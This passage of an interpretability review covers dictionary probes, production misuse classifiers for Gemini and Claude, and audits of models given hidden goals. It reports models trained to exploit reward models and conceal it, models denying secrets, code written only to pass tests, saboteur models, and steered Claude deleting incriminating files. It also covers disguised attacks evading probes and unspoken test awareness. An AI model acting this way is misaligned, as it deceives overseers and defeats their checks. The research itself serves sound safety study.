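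Smith and colleagues think several causes probably contributed to the sparse probes' failure. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not solve the problem. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones. This last possibility undermines the original prediction, because a latent for question marks is as easy to interpret as a latent for violence, and training a sparse probe does not favour the violence latent.

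### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

A single task might have suited dictionaries badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

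For each dataset, the dictionary probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied to raw activations, including a linear probe trained by logistic regression and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who has a pool of methods and picks the one that does best on a separate validation set. They recorded how well the chosen method did on the test data, then added dictionary probes to the pool and repeated the selection. Comparing the best dictionary probe with the best baseline on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more variants to try. Adding a method to the pool can lower the test score. If logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, and a dictionary probe scores 0.91 and 0.88, the practitioner switches to the dictionary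 probe and the test score falls by 0.01.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected this, and hoped for an advantage under four more difficult conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples and at most 1,024.
- Unbalanced classes, where positive examples made up anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the data.
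- Noisy labels, with up to half of them flipped at random.
- A changed distribution, in which the test texts were in another language, for example, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Only eight datasets had such a version.

Adding dictionary probes to the pool did not improve results on average when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. The pool test needs validation data that resemble the test data, so for the other two conditions the team compared one dictionary probe with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

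One failure under a changed distribution is easy to trace. In a task that tested for the phrase "living room", a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it is inactive on the French phrase. Removing irrelevant latents improved the results on at least two of the three tasks the team examined, but by much less than the change of distribution had lowered them. The bigger problem was that relevant latents no longer activated.

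Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic's results had been better. Bricken and colleagues had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt and, for a fair comparison, had done the same with each number in the raw activations. But a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value isn't very informative. When all probes used only the last token, dictionary probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. When only the dictionary probes could use the whole prompt, this rose to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines included an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's data, so they could not confirm that a weak baseline explains the difference.

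### Latents that exposed faulty data

In an early version of DeepMind's experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because the harmful examples were all instructions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the dictionary contributed to the ordinary linear probe's high score. Bricken and colleagues had also found a latent for academic formatting instructions that counted as evidence of harmlessness, and adding such instructions to harmful prompts misled both of their classifiers.

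Kantamneni and colleagues found two more cases. In a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT's, a useful latent responded mainly to full stops, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended with one. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent for bad grammar often did not match the labels. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label on 25 percent.

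Simple baselines also revealed both problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ordinary probe for ChatGPT's text on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. When the ordinary grammar probe classified a sentence labeled "grammatical" as ungrammatical, the label was usually wrong.

Dictionaries still have some advantage here. People can look up a latent's label on Neuronpedia immediately, and a list of latents can separate several accidental patterns that an ordinary probe combines into one score. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single latent was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels. But both teams found the faults with latents before asking whether a simpler method could have found them, and faults are easier to find once you know what to look for.

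### DeepMind's decision and the replies

Smith and colleagues announced with their results that the team would give less priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Nanda, who leads the team, told Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, that the experiment on harmful intent was only one of several reasons. Attempts at other practical tasks had failed, including making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Researchers had also found many faults in the dictionaries, such as absorption, missing features and low sensitivity. The few successes seemed contrived or concerned only discovery, and Nanda thought good uses would be easier to find if the method were as powerful as people had hoped.

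The team still considered dictionaries useful for investigating unexplained behaviour, and it released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. A wider change of strategy followed in December 2025.

Marks replied that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts, not how good the dictionary is. That hypothesis could be false, so even a dictionary containing every concept might not give sparse probes an advantage on new inputs. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person use the labels to choose which latents a classifier may use. Nanda answered that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the dictionary failed to find the right concepts.

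Marks is right that the result is weak evidence about whether a dictionary is complete. This objection applies less to the reconstruction experiment, because that probe could use all the latents and still did worse. Nanda's argument also holds for anyone who wants to use a dictionary as a monitor, since an operator needs to detect harmful requests whether or not the model has a single concept for them.

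Improved dictionaries might perform better, and Smith and colleagues admit they can't easily tell fundamental faults from fixable ones. They mention Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes, as a promising remedy for absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the Matryoshka design. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

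Dictionary probes have succeeded in at least one working product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes using them to detect personal information for AI agents at the Japanese company Rakuten. After training on synthetic examples, they worked on real data "much better than other probes". Goodfire sells interpretability tools and is reporting on its own product. Still, the result makes sense if names and addresses have their own latents, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary probes did better on simple tasks where one latent was highly relevant.

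### One hundred harmful requests in a million

Even an excellent probe can be hard to use when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a probe catches 99 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

The probe flags about 10,000 requests, and only 99 of them are harmful. If the product refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 100 innocent users for each attacker. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent.

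A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this. A probe that ranked one harmless request in a thousand above every harmful one, and all other harmless requests below them, would have an AUROC of 0.999, the same as DeepMind's linear probe. Yet catching even one attacker with it would mean flagging about 1,000 harmless requests in every million.

One solution is a cascade, in which a probe that takes little compute screens every request and a classifier that takes more compute checks only the requests the probe flags. If the second classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, about 94 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain flagged. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If they wrongly flag the same harmless requests, the second stage removes far fewer false alarms.

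### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This work guided the use of probes in the public versions of Gemini. None of the 16 classifiers in the paper's main comparison uses a dictionary.

Probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested with inputs that differed from the training data, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens with a harmful request placed among ordinary code. The simplest probe, which reads one direction at every token and averages the results, missed 99 percent of these long attacks.

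The probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above zero. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 2, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt containing the same request, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it.

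Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but it means that one ordinary token with an accidentally high score can cause a false alarm. If each ordinary token had a one-in-a-million chance of such a score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59 percent chance of containing at least one. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, so one stray token has less effect.

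| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, newly disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
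| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The second row uses a single direction, like the first, but combines the tokens differently. That one direction was enough to find nearly all the long attacks, but it raised far too many false alarms, including on 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The selected probe is more complicated. It passes each activation through a small neural network and then reads the result in ten ways. The researchers trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

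Kramár and colleagues set each probe's cut-off by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. For Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic instead chose to block more harmless requests than with earlier models to miss fewer harmful ones, though it doesn't say whether these classifiers use probes.

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers and had a similar overall error. A cascade that sent the least certain 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty was large.

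The selected probe still misses many deliberately disguised attacks. It missed 2.4 percent of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7 percent. But when another model rewrote each attack as a story, the probe missed 42.5 percent, about twice as many as Flash. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Probes for Claude

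*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads the user's prompt and Claude's answer as Claude writes it. When the probe's score is high enough, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weight.

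The probe is linear, but it covers far more of the model than a concept direction at one layer because it uses the activations from every layer together. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, it let through more attacks when it used fewer layers. With all layers, about 1.4 percent of attacks in a collection of past jailbreaks succeeded. This rate was nearly as low as the Haiku classifier's and lower than a smaller classifier's, although the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

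The probe's mistakes also resembled the Haiku classifier's less than the smaller classifier's mistakes did, which makes the probe more useful in a cascade. Combining the probe with Haiku worked better than combining the two language models, which is good evidence that reading activations helps beyond reading text alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* goes further, claiming that attackers find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its output. The Gemini results are a reason for caution about that claim, since the newly disguised attacks got past the probe more often than they got past a model reading the text.

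People hired to break the complete system made 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours of work. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Anthropic has since applied probes to other risks. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*, the company uses them to flag possible misuse of Claude Opus 4.6 in real time.

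Cunningham and colleagues also ran the cascade on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for Anthropic's first version. It added about 1 percent to the computation. At these rates, out of a million requests, 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would be refused. Nobody has published how many of the requests were really harmful. If 100 in a million were harmful, as in the example above, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes even if the system caught every harmful request.

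## Finding a hidden goal that no one has named

The probes for Gemini and Claude detect harms that people had already described. An auditor examining a new model may have no such description. If training has given the model an unintended goal, nobody has the examples needed to find a concept direction for it, but a dictionary entry might show the auditor what to look for. This is the strongest case for dictionaries, and researchers have tested it by deliberately giving models hidden goals and asking others to find them.

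### Fifty-two fictional biases

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these tests in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their mistakes. A reward model is a network that companies often use to train chat models. It scores answers by predicting how much people would like them.

To give a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku this goal, the team first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The documents claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, from a harmless one for chocolate in recipes to a harmful one against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide why it did so. To win, an auditor had to find the common cause of these behaviors, and noticing one of them, such as the added chocolate,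 was not enough.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three identified the goal. Those three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. Because the fourth team lacked both kinds of access, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

Direct questions rarely work on a model trained to conceal its goal, but Marks and colleagues had some success with indirect prompts. When they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2 percent of samples revealed something about the biases. When it continued a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4 percent did. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the hidden-goal model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and both methods failed almost completely on it.

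The dictionary seems to have helped mainly by leading auditors to the invented documents. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which found the goal in 13 percent of runs, or 42 percent when it pooled the findings of many runs. The agent could succeed when the dictionary was trained on the same text as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the dictionary's training text left them out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore worry that the dictionary may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data. Training such a dictionary requires having that data, which an auditor could instead search directly.

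The Llama replication is more encouraging. Its dictionary was not trained on the invented documents, yet one latent was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding needless decimals or urging the user to vote. But in the original Llama model, the same latent responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its label could easily have misled an auditor. The researchers also knew the goal when they picked this latent out of the 20 most active ones. They did not run a game with blinded auditors, and they are unsure whether the latent would have helped such auditors.

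### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the evidence on dictionaries looks contradictory because it mixes two kinds of task. Detection and steering take a known concept as input, as when someone wants to check whether a text mentions dogs or make a model less sycophantic, and simpler methods usually do better than dictionaries. Discovery has concepts as its output, such as those that predict whether people will click on a headline or those a model uses to add two numbers, and there are far too many candidates to test one by one.

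An unreliable latent also does less harm in discovery than in detection. A detector makes a mistake every time its latent fails to respond. But if a researcher gets the idea from a latent that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label which headlines are about protests, test the idea with those labels, and stop using the latent.

Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two cases. In the first, Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of whole texts, such as headlines, and selected the latents that best predicted clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The comparison is fair, but it concerns headlines, and a dictionary can be useful for studying a collection of texts without matching anything the language model computes.

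The second case does concern a model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme "rabbit" in advance, and interventions confirmed this. However, Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with other ways of finding it. OpenAI's toxic persona latent is closer to what an auditor needs, although the search that found it started from a known failure.

The distinction explains most of the results on steering and detection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as the better steering that Arad and colleagues got by choosing latents carefully. It is less clear whether the success with headlines would carry over to audits. Movva and colleagues could rank every latent by how well it predicted clicks, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no comparable measure.

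### Finding a goal and ruling one out

A dictionary can reveal a hidden goal without being complete. Suppose any of five latents would reveal the goal, and the dictionary has a 60 percent chance of containing each one. That is roughly the share of London boroughs that had latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. If each latent's presence is independent of the others, the chance that the dictionary contains at least one of the five is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent, while the chance that it contains all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent.

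An auditor needs only one of these latents to get a lead, but needs all of them to rule out a hidden goal, and nobody can list the relevant latents for an unknown goal. The missing latents may also share a cause, since leaving the invented documents out of the dictionary's training text probably removed several relevant ones at once.

A failed search is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has one, and uses an agent that finds real hidden goals 13 percent of the time and never reports false ones. If the agent finds nothing, the probability falls only to 47 percent. Audits do much better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been given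 a tendency to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

### Comparing tools on many hidden behaviours

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a word such as "gold" without ever saying it, and another gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. To help a second model guess the secret, the researchers ranked the latents by

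$$\text{score} = \bar{a}\,\log\frac{1}{d}$$

where *ā* is a latent's average activation on the chosen tokens and *d* is how often it is active in general. A latent active on one token in 10,000 counts four times as much as an equally strong one active on one token in ten. The dictionaries consistently improved the guesses, but less than simply starting the model's answer for it with words such as "My secret is".

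Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two methods of instilling the behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with 13 sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

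Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58.0 percent with a tool that had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue. Dictionaries gave little benefit on any type of model. In their best published case, the models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, and the agent found the right subject through latents for AI governance and criticism of government. On one type of model, dictionaries raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but three other tools reached 14 or 15.

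The agent also failed to use some of the evidence it got. One group of models wrote code only to satisfy particular tests and presented it as a complete solution. The agent received a dictionary latent for the format of programming-competition problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have made better use of the latent.

Adding an honesty steering vector lowered the agent's success to 22.3 percent, because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have. But a steering vector computed from prompts that encourage confession was one of the two best tools that used the models' internals. An auditor can therefore use a concept direction to look for an unnamed goal, as long as the concept is general, such as confessing.

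AuditBench's results are a problem for Peng and colleagues' argument. Finding a hidden behaviour is a discovery task, yet the dictionaries did worse than the best methods that used only the models' text.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

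$$h \rightarrow z \rightarrow \hat{h}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The team measured success by the fraction of variance explained. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and reconstructions have an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and some early runs produced gibberish that still allowed good reconstruction. The team therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a model reading them would be processing.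 This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two parts could also have developed a private code hidden in readable sentences. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

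### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case Claude answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka", the only plausible clue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian answers. The descriptions suggested that Claude had become fixated on the user's "real" native language, so the team looked for faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

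In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The team took this as a sign that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

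The method also gave evidence that Claude sometimes suspected a test without saying so. The team read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description mentioned being evaluated. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16 percent in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never expressed suspicion in that test. The rate was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations from users who had allowed training on their data.

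These rates depend on how many tokens the team read, so they are useful mainly for comparing tests. Adding a concept direction for "being tested" raised the rates and subtracting it lowered them, as expected if the descriptions track something real. But in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the method detected suspicion less often than Claude openly stated it, partly because the 50 tokens the team read seldom came from the statement.

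### Natural language autoencoders and the hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied the Haiku model with the 52 biases. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the invented documents, and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without access to the training data, the agent found the hidden goal in 12 to 15 percent of runs with the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3 percent of runs without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model, and it did not reliably help in any condition.

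In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions that called this a known bias of reward models. On nine test prompts, some descriptions named the Oxford study, which did not appear in the autoencoder's training text. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the hidden-goal model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the study. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage, but the sparse autoencoder didn't have it, so the test reflects this difference in starting knowledge as well as the difference between two ways of describing an activation.

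The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through the model covered particular biases but never mentioned reward models. The team had chosen the earlier layer because previous work had located a feature for reward-model bias there, but an auditor searching for an unknown goal would not know this. The team had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it.

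When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. The description for a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, a description for a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

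Most false claims were related to the text. Deleting them hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated claims did, but less than deleting true ones. This may be why the share of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. If mentioning the wrong chronicle brings the reconstruction closer to an activation about Korean records, the loss rewards the verbalizer for mentioning it.

True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the team trusts repeated themes more than single statements. But they could test this rule only on claims about the text, which can be checked by rereading the prompt. A claim that Claude suspects a trick can't be checked that way, and a false belief about the model could recur as easily as a true one.

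### Predicting what the model will do

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model will do when circumstances change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this as a test. They collected thousands of odd behaviours from ordinary conversations, changed the prompts, and measured which changes affected the behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function for generating random numbers, apparently because its inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 answers to 1.

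Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether each change would matter, either from the conversation alone or with a tool that reads activations. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools helped. Across all settings tried on 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004. Three of the four researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

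The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but not the causal link between them. Natural language autoencoders explicitly described that link for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered.

This also helps explain why such tools do better in auditing games. A goal implanted by narrow fine-tuning can show up as something unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a recipe for an omelette. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, where anyone can read it. A goal that developed gradually during normal training might not stand out as clearly as an implanted one.

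Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether the tools were needed to come up with the explanations in Anthropic's case studies. They described four of the behaviours, including the switch to Russian, to two older Claude models without giving the causes. For every behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the published explanation in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Determining which guess is right is often harder than coming up with the guesses.

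The tests used fairly simple behaviours whose causes the researchers could check by changing the prompt. Auditors mostly need the tools where no such check is possible. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable there, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

### A description without a fixed list

A natural language autoencoder keeps part of a dictionary's original aim, because its loss covers the whole activation instead of one chosen concept and nobody has to specify beforehand what the description should mention. Its descriptions can also express relations that a list of active latents does not specify, such as that the user is a Russian speaker writing in English. But they are far from complete, since they leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance at a single layer unexplained.

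The cost is traceability. A dictionary rebuilds an activation as a sum, so the reading of any linear probe on the reconstruction splits exactly into contributions from each latent:

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_d + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

If one latent contributes 3 units to an alarm and another contributes 0.5, an investigator can see which matters more and remove it. A verbalizer's written description of an activation can't be split into numerical contributions like these. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase, and the verbalizer might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

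Researchers can test a description by editing it. In the rabbit rhyme example, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something Claude used. However, the test covers the edited passage as a whole and provides little evidence about the other sentences.

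Proving absence is even harder without a fixed list of latents, which at least lets an auditor check that a particular one is inactive on every token of a long conversation. A verbalizer's description has limited space, so it may leave out deception that another description sampled from the same activation could mention. The verbalizer also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to use on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. And it may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger a model can't describe, even though other methods can detect it in the model's internals.

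## Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the dispute over research strategy

An audit can also fail because the model recognises it as an audit. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a model may not mention it, as when natural language autoencoders detected unspoken suspicions in Claude. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used dictionary latents and simple concept directions to investigate both spoken and unspoken awareness. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later used this investigation as its main example in arguing what the whole field should work on.

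### A perfect score on 100 tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes 100 "honeypots", invented situations that give an AI agent an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, the agent has been sharing a company's private techniques with students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the bad action in none of the 100 situations, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in about 11 percent.

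But more than 80 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it might be in a test, and models rarely do anything harmful after writing this. In the UK AI Security Institute's own scenarios, an early version of the model mentioned being tested 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. However, the new model did no better than older ones when the institute directly asked them to tell tests from real use. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably recognise tests early in training, and that later training made it act on this ability more. The honeypots also closely resembled situations from the model's training, so practice may explain part of the perfect score.

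Testers could leave out trials in which the model's output mentions a test, but this works only if the output does so whenever the model identifies a trial as a possible test. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals to find out whether this was the case.

### Finding the representation of a test

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran an early version and the final version on the same texts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. On the honeypots, the largest rise was in a latent for "fake or suspicious content", which responds to false statements and made-up terms. They measured honeypot activations only on the prompts, so the rise can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested.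 Latents for machine-generated text, for fictional content, and for AI safety and the online communities that discuss it also ranked in the top ten on one or more of the misalignment tests.

The rankings also contained many latents with no obvious connection to testing, such as one for colons in a data format and one for JavaScript code. The researchers picked out the four relevant latents themselves and replaced the automatically written labels with their own. They found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had risen, though they say this doesn't rule out deception. The latents that had fallen included one for mystical, often harmful AI characters, which suggests that training had improved the model's behaviour as well as increasing its evaluation awareness.

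A method that needs no access to activations gave similar evidence. It exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Here ℓ is the score that a model gives to a possible next token. If the old model gives a token a score of 1 and the new model gives it 3, setting α to 1 raises the score to 5. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the amplified Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the ordinary version never mentioned one.

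### Ten latents and four pairs of prompts

To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers tried to weaken it with 14 vectors. Ten were the directions of latents with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these latents came from the rankings, and the researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by checking which latents were active when the model mentioned a test.

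The other four vectors each came from a single pair of prompts. For one, the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario." This is a difference of means with one example on each side. In another pair, one prompt described an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other described an AI having a conversation with a user.

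They subtracted each vector from the activation at every token. They chose the strength by trial and error, aiming to change behaviour visibly without garbling the text, and discarded any answers that a classifier marked as garbled. As a control, they repeated the honeypot experiment with ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength as the others.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
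|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests much less often on the honeypots. Their effect on its actions varied more, with most either leaving the misalignment rate at zero or raising it to between 1 and 5 percent. The random latents reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour depends on the direction of the vector as well as its strength.

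The unsteered model refused to delete the incriminating files and did not mention a test. When researchers subtracted the vector for testing versus conversation, the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the original refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. Subtracting the vector may have damaged its ability to reason about the situation.

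Anthropic also steered the model during 50 longer audits, in which another AI played the users and tools. Subtracting the "fake or suspicious content" latent or the vector for fictional versus real scenarios increased several kinds of bad behaviour much more than steering with random latents did. In one audit, the steered model trained a system on private user data while stating that this broke the rules. When the steered model behaved badly, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or suggestive situations, and it did not pursue harmful goals of its own. No version of the steering made it behave worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

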